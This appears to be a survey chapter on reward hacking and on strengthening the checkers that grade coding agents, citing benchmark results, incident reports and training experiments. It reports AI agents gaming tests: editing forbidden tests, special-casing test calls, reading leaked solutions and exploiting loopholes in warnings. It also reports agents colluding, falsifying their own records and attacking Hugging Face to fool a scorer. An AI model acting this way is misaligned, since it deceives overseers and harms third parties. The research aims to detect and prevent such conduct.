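*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and changed the tests so that no correct program could pass. LiveCodeBench consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench involves fixing bugs in real software projects with many files. In the "one-off" version of a task, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 where the written description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original test remains and a second test requires a different answer for the same input. The agent is told to follow the written description if the tests disagree with it, and not to modify the tests.

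No trajectory can then be both accepted and intended, so the term Pr(A ∩ G) in the expected reward is zero. An agent's pass rate is therefore also its exploit rate.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of exploits. Some of their programs detected a particular test and returned the wrong answer only there. Others counted how many times the test had called them, so they could return a different output for the same input the second time and satisfy two contradictory tests.

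The wording of the instructions strongly affected exploit rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both had exploit rates above 85 percent when the prompt only told them to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When a stricter prompt also told them to stop and explain any flawed test instead of writing code to get past it, the rates fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. Some of the exploits under the looser prompt may have been misunderstandings, because tests are also evidence of what a user wants. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the SWE-bench results above, because Zhong and colleagues used a version of the stricter prompt for those.

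In the standard set-up, an agent that correctly refused to satisfy a flawed test could not end the attempt, and kept receiving reports of failed tests for up to ten submissions. A second set-up addressed this by letting the agent flag the task for a human, which ended the attempt immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's exploit rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option works only if a model is willing to use it, and a binary reward does not encourage that during training, because an agent that flagged a broken task would earn 0, the same as one that failed it.

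Hiding the tests reduced exploits to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests preserved their performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still use the other exploits.

### A planted answer key

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, studied a different temptation. They started from 89 tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line, and added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, as if somebody had left it there by accident. A monitoring program recorded every time an agent opened one of these files. Each agent attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions, from no warning at all to a ban on reading that particular folder. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the files:

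| Model | No warning | "Avoid vulnerabilities" | "Avoid a possible leak" | "Do not access solutions or tests" | Folder named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

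Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a specific leak would close it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate went up, but the increase could be due to chance because there were fewer than 90 runs per condition.

The figures in the first column are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The monitor counts this the same as secret copying. It also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so the total rate of exploits could be higher.

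Some agents treated plain-English warnings as specifications too, and looked for gaps in them. GLM-5.2 was forbidden to read the folder's contents, but reasoned that the instruction did not forbid running the files. Claude Opus 5 was warned about a leak, but read the reference solution to learn its method and argued that this was different from looking up the answer.

Agents opened the folder more often on harder tasks, which fits the idea that they resort to exploits when they can't find an honest solution. But half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so many agents apparently found the files while looking around, before they had much chance to fail.

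### Why the rates cannot be compared

Reports of leading models exploiting tasks go back to at least June 2025, when METR, which tests AI models, described several that had done so on its tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces one of METR's comparisons. The exploit rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer probably intended.

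The newest models can cheat far less often. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results, including 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and the worst is much too large to be chance.

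Exploit rates vary widely between benchmarks, so these figures do not show that rates fell from 80 percent to 0.8 percent in eighteen months. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models exploited between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench but at most 2 percent on EvilGenie. The ranking changed too, since GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted folder and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

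One reason is that the tests offer different opportunities for exploits. ImpossibleBench removes every honest way of passing, while most of the command-line tasks have an honest solution. The tests also count different things. A run with the planted folder counts as soon as the agent opens a file, even if it then fails the task, so the resulting figure is neither an exploit rate as defined here nor a hacked share. Gray Swan's definition includes harmful side effects. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A simple check for free space would still have passed the agent.

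Detection methods also differ. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. It searches for such actions with a language model, which may miss some, so it treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

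A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in other situations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which was released before the model at the top of Gray Swan's list, took unauthorised actions in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt.

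### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a benchmark test run by OpenAI led to a real attack. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, like those in ImpossibleBench, because the weakness could not be exploited, but ExploitGym's developers had not intended this.

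METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They often did so after looking for ways to cheat on an impossible task, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although their reasoning showed that they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks.

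Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal the answers. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore began several large joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these. METR concludes that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

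As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, and a flag obtained by the shortcut would have earned a pass. Because the agents believed the check existed and tried to satisfy it, they did far more damage than the real checker required.

Each agent's goal is less clear. Some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent was simply maximising its own score. But some of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The setting may also have contributed, since the agents' assigned work was breaking into computers, and many joined after reading about other agents' existing plans.

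The investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are disclosed there. The evidence about the motives of the agents under study comes largely from their written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced them.

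### How one agent's exploit reaches others

The Hugging Face agents shared information, encouragement and tasks all at once, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the behaviour came from seeing what others did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on automatically checked tasks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

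When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Seeing a teammate's exploit accepted made cheating much more common. Of the agents that saw this, 94 percent cheated, including agents based on models that rarely cheated alone.

An example of an exploit could make agents more likely to cheat by showing them how or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents the same exploit with different labels. Nearly every agent copied it when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the exploit, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Apparent permission therefore makes cheating more likely, but agents also copy exploits without it.

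The influence also carried over to new problems. When Vaid gave agents a different problem with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had earlier seen an accepted exploit cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A checker can withhold the reward when it catches an exploit, but other agents may already have read the exploit by then.

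### A trace of bad examples in training

Exploits can also pass from one model to another through training data. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For 3, 5, 7 and a target of 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can change both. The reward depends on whether the test passes, but the researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original problem, so they could count exploits exactly.

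Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with this reward. Only two learned to exploit it, and the other six became better at the game. They then repeated the training with those six, but first had the models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Such imitation is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so the set included the cases in which o4-mini had cheated. These made up only 1.2 percent of the examples, or fewer than 200.

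After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96 percent of the final test problems. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

In a further experiment with three small models, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share of exploits. Cheating began earlier when the share was larger. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19 percent when exploits made up 5 percent of the examples, and at around 50 percent when they made up 10 or 20 percent. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80 percent in every case.

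Exploits rose to more than 96 percent of the accepted answers, whereas filtering alone would have left them a tiny share. This rise fits the suggestion by Li and colleagues that overwriting tests spreads because it works on every task.

The models could have behaved this way without learning a general tendency to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, almost always changed the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered exploits without them, left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach. The examples seem to have taught a particular exploit, which the reward then reinforced, although the two models also differ in size.

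Khalifa and colleagues found that the behaviour carried over to other programming tasks, where they used a language model to identify programs written only to pass the visible tests. This suggests that the behaviour is broader than a single trick, but the new tasks had the same format as the original game, and the familiar layout may have prompted it.

Examples can also discourage exploits. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game with a set of demonstrations in which 10 percent were exploits. A model rewarded only for passing the test quickly learned to cheat. Adding a reward learned from the demonstrations produced a model that rarely cheated and solved almost as many problems as one trained on the true reward. The honest majority of the demonstrations influenced this model throughout training, whereas in the original experiments the examples only determined the model's starting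 point.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also misbehave elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise this and related work as showing that training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more often on prompts unlike those they had trained on. According to Faisal, Anthropic published a similar finding in August 2026.

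MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. In the training prompt, they told the model that the exploit was acceptable in this task, so using it no longer went against the instructions and the exploit became part of the intended set G. Inoculation prompting weakened the link between cheating and wider misconduct, but Højmark and colleagues note that it is only a partial solution and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

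Changing the prompt affects the wider misconduct even though the exploit and its reward stay the same, so the misconduct must depend partly on how the exploit relates to the instructions. One explanation is that the model learns to treat passing the check as a goal separate from doing the task. Another is that repeatedly doing what it believes is forbidden makes it more inclined to break rules in general. Permission to use the exploit would weaken both effects, so we can't tell from the remedy's success which explanation is right.

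Højmark and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (a checker that may give more than two scores) rewards. Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right things. They therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They kept these claims out of the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or suspect a test.

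They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking the promise. The share of attempts in which it did so was:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
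|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty thus depended far more on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. Its written reasoning often made this explicit.

A test by Højmark and colleagues provides good evidence that further training made the model more sensitive mainly to the grader, rather than to any belief that researchers plant in it. They measured preferences about programming style, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users or developers, but the results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two other parties against each other.

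The individual rates in the table are less reliable than the differences between them. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and made it more salient to the model. The results also come from a single training run without the safety training a released model would normally receive.

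The same method links reward-seeking to learned exploits. Switching the planted belief changed the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, in the grader's favour by 33 percentage points on average. The change was 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. Learning to exploit one kind of check therefore seems to make a model more responsive to graders in general.

These experiments can't show whether a model values reward for its own sake. It might instead follow the grader to avoid being retrained, or because it takes the grader's preferences as the best evidence of what the task requires. The definition of reward-seeking is meant to cover the first two motives, and behaviour alone might not distinguish them from the third.

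Newer models may also recognise that they are in an experiment. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and wrote the code that the user wanted. In another example, a model sided with users and said it did so because graders would reward this. From its choice alone, it would have seemed to care about what users want.

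## Auditing and strengthening the checker

If learning to exploit one check makes a model more responsive to graders in general, it is better to find the exploits before training starts. A designer can do this by attacking the checker directly, without training any policy.

### Feeding a checker wrong answers

Programmers look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this to checkers. A script generates responses to a task, many of them wrong in some specific way, and records which are correct. The checker the designer plans to use and a stricter one then grade every response. If the planned checker accepts a wrong response that the stricter one rejects, the designer has probably found an exploit, and the type of error shows which rule is missing.

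Suppose the task is 17 + 25 and the checker reads the first number in the response. It would accept "42 looks right, but the final answer is 43". A checker that reads only the number after "Final answer:" would reject a response ending in "Final answer: 43".

Ray planted bugs in checkers for arithmetic, for tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and for short Python functions. The faulty checkers accepted 83, 87 and 56 percent of the wrong responses, and the strict versions accepted none. These rates say little about real checkers, because Ray chose both the bugs and the wrong responses. The effect of adding one rule at a time is more useful:

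| Checker | Rules, in the order Ray added them | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | any number → marked final answer → no contradictions → exact value | 100 → 28 → 28 → 0 of 120 |
| Tool calls | required fields → tool name → argument values → no extra fields → no duplicates → exact format | 437 → 374 → 187 → 124 → 62 → 0 of 500 |
| Python | printed output → returned value → hidden tests | 55 → 26 → 0 of 100 |

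Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted all 40 correct responses and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether they are exploits depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted the 40 correct responses, although it failed to parse more of the wrong ones. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong requests, but only because it could not parse any of them. A false-positive rate of zero is therefore useful evidence only if the checker also accepts correct responses.

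To see what optimisation would do, Ray trained a simple policy with one adjustable score for each response template. The policy reached an average reward of 0.97 on the faulty arithmetic checker, but the strict checker accepted only 17 percent of its responses. Ray did not train a language model, so the experiment can't show how quickly one would find the same bugs.

Fuzzing also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to generate. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a language model as the attacker instead. The attacker can read the checker's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, a judge decides whether the exploit is real, another model repairs the checker, and the attacker tries again against the repaired version.

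### An audit that needed auditing

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited real test suites from 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had reviewed. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests but change the program's behaviour. At least one such patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, which Rajan reported as 28.5 percent.

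That figure was too high. In a later version of the paper, Rajan compared each patch with the official fix by running both. On three of the 14 tasks, every patch that passed behaved like the official fix, so the supposed exploits were correct solutions. That leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. A patch can also behave differently from the official fix and still be valid. Counting only patches that a human reader judged to be exploits gives 16.3 percent, and counting only those that behaved differently on an input described in the bug report gives 8.2 percent.

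The rate also depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found passing patches that behaved differently from the official fix on 28 of the 49 tasks (57 percent) when it had seen up to 30 lines of that fix. Without those lines, its rate was 32 percent. All 49 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

Rajan then had a language model write new tests to block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the official fix failed 65. In one run, a judge model concluded that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A new test is useful only if the official fix passes it and the exploit fails it, and checking this requires running the test on both.

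Rajan used this stricter procedure to attack newer benchmarks and found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2. One task was to write a program that rewrites database queries, and the exploit was a table of the 16 tested queries. Models alone judged which patches were wrong.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of the benchmark's original 731 tasks for revision by engineers, and a later round that flagged 200. The benchmark's developers also cut off network access after a model copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

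### The cost of stricter tests

Adding tests can also make a checker reject correct work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified using the official fixes. The project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular details of the official fix. After they revised or removed these tests, the stronger suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

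False negatives are common in existing test suites too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. When a model suspected that a test was too strict, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the official fix in the detail in question. The audit concluded that 1,091 tasks, almost half, had tests that could reject a correct patch. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the task description and leave the tests unchanged. This changes the intended set G to match the checker, which is sensible when the requirement is reasonable and the task's author forgot to state it.

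### Training on leaky tests

An audit like Rajan's can show that exploits exist, but not what a policy learns from them. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks. In one group of five runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same.

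The leaky tests inflated the average training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On 292 new tasks, graded with the larger suites, the models trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained on the leaky tests. With 95 percent confidence, the difference was below 0.75 points, half the limit Zhang had set beforehand for calling the effect small.

A small audit before training predicted which tasks would produce false positives. Zhang drew 16 answers to each task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the fraction that failed the larger suite. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this fraction and the false-positive rate during training was 0.80. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded answers failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. Repairing 18 test suites would have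 removed about half of the false positives.

Rajan's and Zhang's results are compatible because a task can permit an exploit that a policy rarely produces. Rajan also audited a benchmark called DeepSWE 1.1 and found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks, but could confirm only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing patches from leading models. That rate, 0.9 percent, is a lower bound. Another tool rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but it examined different attempts and used a different standard of proof.

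Zhang's models also had little to learn from the leaks. All passing answers earn the same reward, so a group of sampled answers favoured wrong programs only when every passing answer was a false positive. This happened in about 12 percent of groups with any passing answer. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. This fits the earlier finding that errors specific to one task tend not to spread.

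Counting the false positives also overstates the problem. Zhang examined all 2,821 from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6 percent were wrong programs. In most of the other cases, the larger test suite was at fault, for example because it rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow.

In 800-step runs with two other small models, Zhang again found no growth in exploits, though the result for one of them was too uncertain to rule out growth. None of this shows that weak tests are safe for a large model on long tasks, where it might discover a trick that works everywhere. At this scale, better tests helped mainly by measuring progress more accurately.

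### Seven faulty checkers and one exact one

Zhang had to use another imperfect test suite as the standard of correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead constructs a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly. The task concerns access policies, which are lists of rules for allowing or blocking actions such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so a program can try them all.

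The language model receives a policy, a request and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. A good explanation cites the features that caused the decision and no others. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. The true score, which Arunkumar and colleagues call faithfulness, combines two quantities:

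- Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason.
- Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever minimal reason it covers best.

The score is 2PR / (P + R), with deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven faulty versions of this checker:

- The outcome-only checker looks only at whether the explanation states the right decision.
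- The sufficiency checker asks how far the cited features settle the decision, and ignores irrelevant extras.
- The recall-only checker leaves out precision.
- The noisy checker randomly misreads which features the explanation cites.
- The coarse checker can't tell related features apart.
- The outdated checker uses a policy with one rule missing.
- The judge uses a language model to identify the cited features.

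Before training, they measured each checker's selection error. Take two explanations with different true scores, and ask whether the faulty checker prefers the worse one. The selection error is the probability that it does, with a tie counting as half an error. Suppose the only minimal reason has three features, and compare four explanations. The sufficiency scores of 0.70 and 0.50 are invented:

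| Features cited | True score | Sufficiency | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three relevant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 |
| The three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One irrelevant one | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The sufficiency checker ties the first and third explanations and wrongly prefers the third to the second. A tie counts as half an error, so its selection error over the six pairs is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The outcome-only checker ties every pair, so its error is 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

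Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker and scored it on 96 new cases. Its true score before this training was 0.731. Two figures in a cell refer to two runs:

| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Steps with no update | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated policy | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
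| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noisy, 5% of features misread | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |

In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the trained model scored 0.940 on the checker while its true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to include irrelevant features in its explanations. Near the end of training, it explained one blocked email by citing eight features, of which only three mattered. That explanation had perfect sufficiency, but its precision was 3/8 and its true score was 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have prevented this.

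The outcome-only checker failed differently because the prompt already stated the decision, so nearly every response repeated it and earned a 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight responses in the group earned the same reward, so those steps gave the model nothing to learn from. Outcome checks are more informative on tasks where the outcome is hard to get right.

The outdated policy and the judge did no clear harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even when their scores were wrong. A 15 percent chance of misreading each feature was harmful, but with ten features, about 80 percent of responses have at least one feature misread.

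Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss in true score is proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. When this product was the same, the loss was 2.3 times as large for checkers that overrated explanations on average as for those that underrated them.

They then repeated the work with new training code, two models and several settings. Padding reappeared, and the sufficiency checker did damage in all ten comparisons, clearly in seven. But the damage was smaller than in the original experiment, where the true score ended 0.22 below the score reached with the exact checker. In the new experiments the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10. Differences in the number of trainable parameters and in numerical precision did not explain this. The formula's constants did not carry over either, although overrating was still the more harmful error.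 Training on real access policies was uninformative because the task was too easy, and no model above 4 billion parameters fitted the hardware. Selection error is therefore a useful warning sign, but designers can't use it to predict how much harm to expect.

### Hidden tests and second opinions

A designer can hide some tests from the agent and compare its scores on the visible and hidden tests. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for large programming tasks. For a database, the visible tests cover each kind of query separately, and the hidden tests combine them. Every model tested could pass all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with task complexity. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, though ordinary bugs in combining features would produce it too.

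Hidden tests need an author who anticipates realistic uses, and they miss whatever both the visible and hidden suites leave out. They also lose some of their value if the designer uses them as the reward, because the policy learns which programs pass even without access to the tests.

Requiring several checkers to agree helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each accept 10 percent of wrong responses. If their errors are independent, only 1 percent of wrong responses pass both, but if they accept the same wrong responses, 10 percent still do. Each added checker can also reject correct responses that the others accept.

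Zhang's results suggest that using a different company's model doesn't make a checker independent, though they come from an exploratory study and involve only two judges. The judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared correct programs with wrong ones that had passed the original tests. When a small model had written the wrong programs, the judge rated the correct one higher in about 89 percent of pairs. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written both, the figure was 62 percent, and a judge from another company did no better on the same programs.

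### Rewarding the steps

In mathematics, a designer can reward the reasoning as well as the final answer. An outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, is reliable if the checker is, but it doesn't show which step was wrong. Process rewards score each step and so give more information, but *VeriGate* (2026) points out that they usually come from a trained model with its own exploitable errors.

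Scoring individual steps can reward the wrong thing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) scores a solution by the proportion of its steps that are correct, and warns that this can encourage models to write too many steps. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75. Adding four trivial steps that the checker counts as correct raises the score to 0.875 without fixing the mistake. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step scores may favour fluent solutions with wrong answers. To address this, it adjusts the scores according to whether the final answer was right, and uses them only to compare responses.

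Whether process rewards are worth the risk depends on how easily a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely did this on math problems. But when models chose the better of two responses, they often chose correctly and gave a flawed justification. A random guess between two options is right half the time, so an outcome reward on this task is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

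### Checking whether the response answers the request

Many instructions combine a request with a condition that a program can check, such as "explain how vaccines work, using exactly five numbers". *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the checker tests only the condition, a model can pass without fulfilling the request. Given such a condition, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Judges rated this reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the condition.

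Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Across five small models, the share of conditions met rose from 27 to 45 percent, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

To protect quality, Yoon and colleagues compute the response's probability under the base policy, given a prompt that contains only the request. An answer that ignores the request should be improbable. But when they simply rewarded higher probability, the policy learned a new exploit, filling its responses with repeated phrases, which are easy to predict. The average length more than tripled, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 in the model they tested.

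The final method, CALIF, sets a lower and an upper limit on a response's probability given the request alone. The lower limit is the probability of an answer that the base policy wrote with the condition in its prompt, and the upper limit is the probability of an answer it wrote without the condition. A response that meets a condition earns a small bonus if its probability lies between the limits, no bonus if it is lower, and no reward at all if it is higher. With CALIF, models met 35 percent of conditions, and quality averaged 4.59, slightly above its level before training.

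CALIF needs no extra judge, but it requires a base policy that already answers requests well, and it can miss errors that are plausible under that policy. Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus for a high rating from a stronger judge model. The resulting models scored higher on the paper's quality measure but met fewer conditions. The quality comparison favours the judge because the judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation.

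### What a stronger checker still accepts

All these repairs replace the accepted set A with another set. If a response must pass two checks, the new set is the intersection of the sets that each check accepts. This intersection is often much smaller than A, but any exploits left in it still earn the full reward.

A failed search for exploits is limited evidence that none remain. If 3,000 independent attempts find no exploit, a designer can be 95 percent confident that the chance per attempt is below about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a training run with a million responses could still produce up to a thousand exploits and would reward every one. The rate may also change as training changes the policy. In Rajan's audit of Terminal-Bench 4.1, the attacker found exploits on only 2 of 62 tasks, but one was a Lean proof that passed because it had switched off the kernel's check.

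The exact checker built by Arunkumar and colleagues can also reward unintended answers. In tests on real access policies that none of the models had seen, the model trained to pad its explanations cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest average score, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the untrained model. The difference may be due to chance, but the scoring formula did not penalise padding enough for the score to reveal it.

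## Why a yes-or-no goal does not limit effort

Suppose a designer has fixed the checker so that it always correctly detects whether the agent did what the specification asks. The highest possible reward is 1, and an ordinary attempt nearly always earns it. An agent that maximises the probability of success may still have a reason to do more after completing the task, because it can never make that probability exactly 1.

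### The broom and the cauldron

The usual illustration is from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page in an online AI alignment reference, turns the story into a decision problem. The broom's utility, the number it assigns to an outcome, is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility therefore equals its probability of success.

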